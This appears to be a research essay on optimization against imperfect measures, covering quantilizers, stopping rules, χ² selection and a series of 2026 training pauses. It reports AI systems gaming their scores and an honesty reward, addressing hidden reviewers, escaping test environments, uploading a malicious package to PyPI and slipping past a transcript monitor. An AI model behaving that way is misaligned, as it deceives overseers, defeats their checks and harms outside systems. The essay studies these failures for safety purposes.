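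For seven of the failures, 28 experienced safety researchers also proposed methods. The agents' best method beat the best human one for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 methods, so luck inflates it. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so automation could make each round of correction much cheaper.

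In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent on an automated safety audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model. But Sonnet 5 was optimizing the score on this audit, so the 65 percent may overstate progress toward the true goal.

The study contains a small example of an imperfect measure missing harm. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's general abilities, but their check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten selected methods. Each drop was small enough to pass, but if the methods did no harm, all ten scores would fall by chance only about once in a thousand times.

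The agents also gamed their own scores. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often when an agent retrained the same model to get a higher score by chance. The study does not report any of these as methods. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent with a stronger drive for reward might manipulate the evaluation or hide its cheating better.

The paper version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), has a narrower title that fits the evidence better. The agents had benchmarks for every failure they corrected, but there can be no benchmark for a failure that nobody has noticed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when research tasks are hard to check, automated work may contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents detect, leaving everyone falsely confident.

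Correcting exploits faster helps less when most of the time is spent noticing them. If people in the opening example needed 25 of their 30 days to notice an exploit and 5 to correct it, instant correction would only reduce the share of time under exploitation from 50 to 45 percent.

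## Would limiting the optimizer do better?

A developer who can't correct a measure fast enough can cap how strongly the system optimizes it. The measure then only has to stay accurate up to that cap, however capable the optimizer becomes. It is hard to choose a cap that is low enough to be safe but high enough for the system to be useful.

### Choosing at random from the top of a trusted distribution

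Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. The quantilizer starts from a distribution D over actions that people trust, such as the actions a competent person might take. It ranks these actions by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random in proportion to D. With q = 1 it imitates D, and as q shrinks it approaches picking the highest-scoring action.

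Let h(a) be an action's hidden cost, which is any harm that the proxy leaves out, and let Q(a) be the quantilizer's probability of picking the action. The guarantee takes two lines:

- Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a, because the system only rescales the part of D that it keeps.
- Multiplying by h(a) and adding up, the average hidden cost under Q is at most 1/q times the average under D.

Suppose one in 10,000 of a trusted engineer's plans causes an accident costing 1 million, and the rest do no hidden harm, so the engineer's average hidden cost is 100 per plan. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's average is at most 10,000, and at most one in 100 of its plans causes the accident. The quantilizer reaches these limits only if every dangerous plan ranks in the top 1 percent. If a dangerous plan ranks first, a maximizer picks it every time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to a large heap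 of apples with one rotten apple, where a random pick is very likely safe but hard optimization may select only bad ones.

The proof holds however bad the proxy is. Best-of-n has a similar bound, since an action's chance of appearing among n draws is at most n·D(a), but the quantilizer achieves a higher average proxy score for the same bound. If proxy scores are normally distributed, the top 1 percent averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 100 draws averages 2.51. Lowering q from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the quantilizer's average only to 3.96, while the bound on hidden harm rises from 100 to 10,000 times that of D.

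According to MIRI's own summary, quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason may be that the 1/q factor in the bound compounds with each step. If an agent quantilizes ten successive steps with q = 0.01, some sequences can become 10²⁰ times as likely as under D. Keeping the factor at 100 for the whole sequence would mean drawing each step from the top 63 percent, which is close to imitating D.

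The guarantee also assumes that hidden benefits don't offset hidden costs. Suppose half of the trusted plans do unmeasured harm of 100 and the other half do unmeasured good of 100, so the average harm under D is zero. If the proxy ranks the harmful half higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 does harm of 100 every time. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the proxy can overstate performance without limit but understate it only by a limited amount. If both errors can be unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee.

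Carey tried quantilizers in three simulated tasks. In one, a hopping robot's proxy was how far it leaned forward, while its true score counted distance and time upright. Full optimization earned a high proxy score but a low true score in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. But they beat plain imitation only on the hopping robot, and the advantage was clear only at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including the pinball game, the only task that met the theorem's conditions. The pinball data had only 380 games, so small values of q left very little to imitate.

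A similar-looking rule has no such bound. *When to use quantilization* considers a system that picks the single action with the highest proxy score plus a bonus for being likely under D. A quantilizer's bound depends on its randomness, but this system puts all its probability on one action, so the hidden harm from that action can be arbitrarily large.

### Stopping before the true reward can fall

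Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule from geometry. They represent a policy as a vector, or list of numbers, recording how often it takes each action in each situation. They represent a reward as a vector of the value it gives each action in each situation. Every training step moves the policy vector in some direction. They measure the distance between the proxy and the true goal as the angle between the two reward vectors, after discarding differences that no policy can affect.

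Training first moves straight toward higher proxy reward. When it reaches a limit on what any policy can do, it has to slide along that limit, at some angle φ to the proxy direction. If the true reward may lie up to θ away from the proxy on the other side, the step can lower it once φ + θ passes 90 degrees. Since the proxy gain per unit of distance is proportional to cos φ, the developer should stop when

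proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × the largest possible gain per unit of distance.

With θ = 10 degrees, training can continue until the gain falls to 17 percent of its maximum. With θ = 30 degrees it has to stop at 50 percent, and with θ = 60 degrees at 87 percent.

In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments on small simulated worlds, the true reward dropped in 19.3 percent of cases without the stopping rule and in none with it. But the rule also lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. This is because it stops optimization as soon as any reward within θ of the proxy might fall, even though most of the others would still be rising.

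If the developer underestimates the angle θ, the decline can be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or from expert judgments of the true reward. But the angle doesn't depend on how often the starting policy reaches a situation, so an estimate from ordinary behavior could be much too small.

### Penalties that react to rare answers

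A KL penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed, but the χ² measure from the work on correlated proxies is far more sensitive to rare answers, because it squares the ratio of new to old probabilities. In the earlier example, the system exploited heavy-tailed errors with a KL divergence of about 0.0003 nats, but its χ² is about 100 million.

A penalty on χ² therefore limits how much error the system can exploit. If ε is the proxy's root-mean-square error on the starting system's answers, then

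average error under the new system ≤ √(1 + χ²) × ε.

This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and it needs only a finite ε, not light tails.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply the χ² penalty when selecting answers, without training the language model. With penalty weight c, the χ² solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by (score − λ)/c if the score exceeds a threshold λ, and by zero otherwise. The KL solution multiplies it by e^(score/c) instead. For scores between 0 and 1 and c = 0.1, the KL solution can increase the probability of the best answer relative to the worst by a factor of 22,000, while the χ² solution never makes any answer more than 11 times as likely as before.

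Huang and colleagues' algorithm draws n answers, computes a threshold λ from their scores, and accepts each answer with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds λ. Once n is large enough, more draws barely change the result. In best-of-n, n sets both how widely the system searches and how hard it selects, and Huang and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss of best-of-n keeps growing with n.

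They compared the two methods with up to 8,192 draws. These are the changes in accuracy on the GSM8K math problems, relative to the starting model, Phi-3-Mini:

| Reward model | Best-of-n | χ² selection |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The penalty improved results with the weakest reward model but made little difference with the best ones. The comparison favors χ² selection, because Huang and colleagues used the best penalty weight they found for it but kept best-of-n at 8,192 draws, and best-of-n might also have done better with fewer. Many of the differences in their full results were not statistically significant.

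### Should an agent aim at the score at all?

The alignment researcher Alex Turner thinks designers should not build an agent to maximize a grader's output, with or without a cap. If an agent's goal is to get the highest possible rating for a plan to make diamonds, it has a reason to look for a plan that fools the grader, because such a plan would achieve that goal. Turner thinks the same problem arises even with a goal as simple as planting flowers, so it doesn't come from the complexity of human values.

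Turner compares two children. One cares about his mother's evaluation of how hard he works, and as he gets cleverer he finds ways to sway it. The other cares about working hard. He still judges his plans, but he compares a few and has no interest in finding one that would fool his own judgment. Turner is also doubtful about quantilizing a grader's output, because someone has to find a base distribution and a threshold that yield mostly good plans.

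This objection concerns what an agent aims at, and Turner doesn't extend it to using scores in training. But training on a score already selects for maximizing it to some degree. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned a high score, including behavior that fooled the grader. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* describes a scenario in which developers catch some of an AI system's misbehavior and penalize it. Training then favors a system that is better at avoiding detection, until the developers see no misbehavior at all. The earlier finding that models reason more about grading as training proceeds gives this scenario some support, though the scenario itself is not an experiment.

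Critics also note that comparing only two or three plans can still be unsafe, depending on what generated them, and that an agent may pick up unintended values in training. I think Turner's argument is a good reason not to add a deliberate search for the highest score on top of training. But we still need a proxy that can withstand the training.

### What a cap costs

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that general limits on optimization are not worth their drawbacks as a safeguard, because they restrict all of an agent's planning and not just the harmful part. It presents limits on the training horizon as more promising. If no update depends on outcomes beyond a short horizon, training doesn't reward schemes whose benefits come later, and performance on short tasks doesn't suffer. It cites work by Farquhar and colleagues in which this kind of training, combined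 with approval of each step, avoided multi-step reward hacking. Karwowski and colleagues likewise found smaller declines in short-sighted agents.

A developer who caps its optimizer may lose customers to competitors who don't. The capped system looks worse in any ordinary comparison, which shows the lower performance but not the harm that the cap prevents.

Choosing the cap also takes a measurement, and mistakes in it have different consequences:

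| Cap | What the developer has to estimate | If the estimate is too optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | Average hidden cost of the trusted distribution | The bound rises in proportion |
| Early stopping | Largest angle between proxy and true reward | The guarantee fails |
| χ² selection | The proxy's error, and how often the starting system gives good answers | The bound on the loss gets worse |
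| Best-of-n | Number of draws at the point of divergence | The true score declines |

The quantilizer's estimate is the easiest to get because it concerns ordinary behavior rather than behavior under strong optimization. To establish with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 trusted plans causes an accident, a developer needs to sample about 30,000 of them and find no accidents. But somebody has to recognize the accidents, and there may be no trusted plans to sample for tasks that no person can do.

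Raising the optimization pressure slowly and watching for a decline is less reliable. *Embedded Agency* warns that manipulation by the system itself won't show up until the optimization is powerful enough, so mild tests may miss it.

### Using a cap and a better measure together

A cap limits how far the system moves, and a better measure reduces the error within that range. For best-of-n, 1 + χ² is about n/2, so the bound on average error is roughly ε√(n/2). Halving ε allows four times as many draws at the same bound. An ensemble equivalent to 1.5 independent judges allows only 1.5 times as many, if all of the error is the kind that averaging reduces. These are worst-case figures, and combining a cap with a better measure can do better in practice. In experiments by Coste and colleagues, pessimistic ensembles needed a KL penalty only a twentieth as large as a single reward model did.

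Limiting the optimizer can't fully make up for a poor measure. Huang and colleagues prove that no way of selecting answers can guarantee a loss much below ε√m, where ε is the proxy's error and m is larger the more rarely the starting system gives the answers an ideal system would. If the starting system is right 5 percent of the time and the ideal one always is, m is 20. Once a selection method reaches this limit, only a more accurate proxy or a better starting system can improve the guarantee.

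Karwowski and colleagues suggest using the stopping rule to decide when to revise the measure. The developer stops training when the rule requires it, collects more information about the true reward, and resumes if θ has shrunk. Cutting θ from 30 to 10 degrees, for example, would let training continue until the proxy gain fell to 17 percent of its maximum instead of 50 percent. They have explored this only briefly, and the method works only if the new information covers the situations that further training will reach.

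## What is delay worth if divergence comes anyway?

Pausing to improve the measure, as Karwowski and colleagues suggest, moves the point of divergence, but a stronger optimizer will eventually reach the new one. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what people can finish before the failure and how well prepared they are when it comes.

### When a temporary remedy is enough

No task needs unlimited optimization. If the best of 1,000 sampled summaries is good enough, a reward model that starts to fail at a million samples is as good as one that never fails, as long as nobody samples that many.

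A similar argument applies to AI safety as a whole. AI systems might help people solve the hardest safety problems while still too weak to do catastrophic damage. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way of training against a reward model. In *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (Buck, 2022), Buck Shlegeris expects RLHF to go badly as a complete plan if the feedback comes from unaided people. But Shlegeris supports research on partial methods if they would improve the eventual plan or if later methods depend on them.

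A commenter on Buck's post, davidad, wrote out the reasoning behind this view, while doubting several of its premises. Let P be the capability of the strongest available system, and suppose a safety method can turn it into a safe system with capability λP, where λ is between 0 and 1. Helping people end the period of greatest danger takes capability P₁. A treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to seize control, takes P₂. People then have a safe period in which to get the help they need only if

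λ > P₁/P₂.

Suppose helping takes 60 units and seizing control takes 100. With λ = 0.5, a safe system becomes useful only when P reaches 120, which is too late because P has already passed 100. With λ = 0.8, it becomes useful at 75, so people can use it until P reaches 100. If capability grows by 10 percent a year, that period lasts three years. If capability jumps from 70 to 105 between one system and the next, there is no such period.

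The doubtful premises are that seizing control takes more capability than helping, that a single number can describe a safety method, and that capability grows gradually. Rohin Shah, another commenter, replied that weaker premises would be enough. If a method makes a system better at the useful task and no better at seizing control, it can't lower the chance of finishing the task safely, whether or not capability grows gradually. Shah conceded that this is no longer a theorem when the method's effects are uncertain, but still considered it a strong argument.

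Developers can also use the extra time to improve the measure. Buck points out that developers would be much better off if aligning a model took thousands of labels from their best annotators instead of millions from anyone available. AI systems that are still reliable can help, as Anthropic's automated researchers did with failures people had already identified.

Institutions may also be better prepared for a failure that comes later. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests in 2026, Anthropic asked outside testers to check that the test system is isolated before every evaluation, confirm that the task has a solution, and tell the model what is off limits. But these rules were a response to real failures, so a remedy that postpones small failures may also postpone the lessons from them.

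### What delay can hide

A remedy may remove only the failures people can see. For example, davidad argues that people who rate answers tend to prefer an impressive fabrication to "I don't know," so training on their ratings favors fabrications that look well reasoned. Anthropic tries not to train on a model's written reasoning, out of concern that such training teaches the model to hide its actual reasoning.

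Buck agrees that RLHF selects for models that look aligned, which makes any remaining misalignment hard to detect. Buck also expects such models to fool some researchers and policymakers, but still defends RLHF research because developers need only a little RLHF to make a model look aligned, so a boycott by safety researchers would have changed little. That is a good argument against the proposed boycott, but it doesn't make hidden failures easier to find.

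Suppose a system causes 60 visible failures and 40 hidden ones a month. A correction removes 90 percent of the visible failures and 10 percent of the hidden ones, leaving 6 and 36. The total has fallen by 58 percent, but observers see a fall of 90 percent. The correction was worth making, but if people overestimate the improvement and so use the system three times as much, the monthly total rises to 126, more than before the correction.

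Capability keeps growing during the delay, and the remedy may speed up that growth. Buck thinks it quite plausible that work on RLHF made AI systems easier to sell and noticeably accelerated the development of highly capable AI. A remedy that would have lasted ten years lasts eight if it attracts enough investment to make optimization grow 25 percent faster.

Greater capability can also turn a harmless weakness into a serious one. OpenAI found this with its model for long tasks. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction in their test environment. The new model often kept trying, including by looking for ways out, and found weaknesses that earlier models had left alone.

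Delaying a failure reduces its harm only if preparation outpaces the growth in the stakes. Suppose the damage a failure would do to an unprepared world grows by 50 percent a year, and preparation reduces the share of that damage that would still occur. If that share halves every year, a failure three years from now does 42 percent as much harm as one today. If it falls by only 20 percent a year, the later failure does 73 percent more harm. For delay to break even, the share has to fall by a third every year.

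### How long a remedy lasts

Suppose the true score starts to fall after 23 nats of optimization against a reward model, which for best-of-n means drawing about 26 billion answers. A remedy doubles the limit to 46 nats just as developers reach the old one. If they draw ten times as many answers each year as the year before, they add log 10, or 2.3, nats a year, and the remedy lasts ten years. If the number of nats itself doubles every year, the remedy lasts one year.

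More generally, a remedy that multiplies a limit of L nats by m buys (m − 1)L/a years if optimization grows by a nats a year. If optimization doubles every T years, the remedy buys T × log₂ m years. Starting from 23 nats:

| Remedy | New limit in nats | Time bought if search grows tenfold a year | Time bought if nats double every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles the limit | 46 | 10 years | 1 year |
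| Multiplies it by 1.5, as an ensemble worth 1.5 independent judges might | 34.5 | 5 years | 7 months |
| Adds 2.3 nats | 25.3 | 1 year | 7 weeks |

If search grows tenfold a year, doubling the limit again, from 46 to 92 nats, delays divergence by 20 years. If the number of nats doubles every year instead, the same change delays it by only one year.

Best-of-n fits the slower pattern, but nats may grow much faster under reinforcement learning. If they grow with the square of training, as in Gao and colleagues' unpenalized runs, ten times as much training each year would multiply them by 100, and doubling the limit would add only about eight weeks. A KL penalty would slow this growth, and those short runs with small models are weak evidence about the largest ones. Still, LawrenceC, another commenter on Buck's post, says that reinforcement learning finds sentences at more than 30 nats "all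 the time," while best-of-n would need about 10 trillion draws to reach one. Such training would exceed a limit of 23 nats.

The limit may also be lower for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n. In the same discussion, Erik Jenner considers a normally distributed proxy and true goal with a correlation of 0.7. Picking the highest proxy score from 1,000 draws raises the proxy by an average of 3.2 standard deviations and the true goal by 2.3. Training could instead raise the average proxy score by the same amount and leave the true goal unchanged, because it can change how the system produces answers. Jenner is unsure how often real training does this. If it happens often, a remedy will delay divergence for less time in training than under best-of-n.

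AI may further shorten the time a remedy lasts by speeding up its own development. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. If optimization pressure also grows twice as fast, a remedy that would have lasted ten years lasts five.

A pause can be compared with a remedy in the same way. If nats double every year, halting all optimization for six weeks gains as much time as raising the limit by 8 percent. The limit will be unchanged when training resumes unless the developer also improves the measure during the pause.

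### Six interruptions in 2026

Delay is useful if someone can tell when the limit is near, the developer stops there, and people use the time well. Interruptions at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are a test of these conditions.

OpenAI describes its summer pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic describes three earlier interruptions of its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI's statement on its autumn pause appears in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the last delay.

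| When and who | What stopped | Trigger | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, Anthropic | One training run, which went back three days | Signs of reward hacking | Changed the training tasks and resumed from an earlier copy |
| April, Anthropic | Changes to training tasks, for about a month | New tasks came in faster than the company could check them | Rebuilt its review process, flagged over 10 percent of tasks and fixed them before reuse |
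| July and August, OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run until August 28 | The attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability | Isolated and tested its research systems, and extended monitoring |
| July and August, Anthropic | Outside hacking tests, and riskier training tasks for several weeks | Break-ins by Claude models during tests | Added real-time blocking and stronger isolation |
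| September 20 to October 1, OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | A research model used a configuration error to reach the internet | Had AI agents look for ways out, and repaired the weaknesses they found |
| November to January, Anthropic | The start of pretraining for its next model, for at least six weeks | No incident, but a decision to require higher standards | Moved staff to safety and security work |

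Some of these events were mainly containment failures, in which a test system had internet access it shouldn't have had, and didn't involve a proxy score that had stopped tracking the true goal. But Anthropic reports that training tasks that allow or require cheating contribute disproportionately to misaligned behavior, so the quality of the measure matters even when the visible failure is a break-in.

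### Could the companies tell when to stop?

In February, Anthropic noticed early that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. The model was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Going back three days was enough to recover a copy that had not yet learned this behavior.

The summer's warnings came too late. Anthropic acknowledges in its assessment of the incidents that tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it discovered a fourth, which had happened in January. It later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

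New monitors have only partly solved this problem. Anthropic found that its monitors for blocking actions in real time reliably caught the behavior from these incidents. But a monitor that checks transcripts afterwards would have missed the PyPI upload, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still took offensive actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

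A company can also stop when a system becomes capable enough for a failure to be dangerous. OpenAI did this with Astra, the model that became GPT-6 Astra. On August 7 it concluded that Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help, and it tightened its controls before confirming this. This kind of test measures how much harm a failure could do but not how close the proxy is to failing.

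The faster optimization grows, the less time a warning gives developers. Suppose the warning appears at 80 percent of a 46-nat limit. Developers have four years to respond if search grows tenfold a year, but less than four months if the number of nats doubles every year.

Anthropic's November delay didn't depend on such a sign. According to the essay that StanislavKrym quotes, the company wanted better alignment and security before training its next generation of models. Stopping early makes up for not knowing where the limit is, but the company loses time even if the limit was far away.

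### Would they stop for long enough?

Both companies stopped work that mattered to them commercially. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that OpenAI may be the first leading AI company to commit to slowing one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability. OpenAI also set a rule for individual alerts. If its monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule is useful because it makes uncertainty a reason to pause rather than to continue.

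The evidence about longer pauses is less encouraging. Anthropic promised to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but Axios reports that it withdrew this promise in February 2026. In his November essay, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes him calling a complete stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," although he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

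Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before a new model can help build its successors. UNN notes that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days, and attributes the difference to competition and pressure from investors. If each generation took 90 days and all work on the next one had to wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 16 percent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 67 to 100 percent. The real effect would be smaller, because developers can keep working with the previous model.

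The pauses were also partial. OpenAI continued smaller training runs during the summer. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller research projects continue during its delay and will make up some of the lost time. Continuing this work may be sensible, since researchers need some experiments to improve a measure, but it means a six-week delay gains less than six weeks.

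In each case, the company itself decided when conditions were good enough to resume. Amodei says Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, which would be a stronger test than any pause so far. He also wants legislation to block companies from training or releasing models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A company that expects its rivals to stop too has less reason to resume early, but each needs a way to check that the others have stopped.

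### Did they use the time?

Both companies did substantial security work during their pauses. OpenAI's autumn pause lasted 11 days. According to the statement in The Tribune, AI agents testing the company's defenses found unknown software flaws that let them escape their test environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired these flaws before resuming. According to UA.News, Anthropic has used its longer delay to fix more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and move dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow.

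It is harder to tell whether this was enough. OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28, and 23 days later a research model reached the internet through a configuration error. The company says it contained the incident, so the earlier work may have limited the damage without preventing the failure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had also found weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified the fixes.

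OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face attack, using very hard or impossible hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. This is a real improvement, but OpenAI already knew about the failure.

Much of this work limits the harm a system can do when its measure fails, but doesn't move the point of divergence. Isolation and monitoring are valuable because they limit that harm, but they use resources for as long as the system runs. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the model use being monitored. If a stronger system gets around these safeguards, the same faulty reward may still be shaping its behavior.

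OpenAI also worked on its reward models, but Anthropic's interruptions in February and April are the clearest examples of repairing the measure. Anthropic's work on deliberately bad training suggests why such repairs matter. In simulations, a model trained on 80 real but exploitable tasks broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Before this training, the same model did not behave as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

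The comparison with the earlier copy is good evidence that flawed rewards can cause such behavior. Training on so many bad tasks at once probably exaggerates the effect of the few that slip into an ordinary run. But some did slip in, partly because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms.
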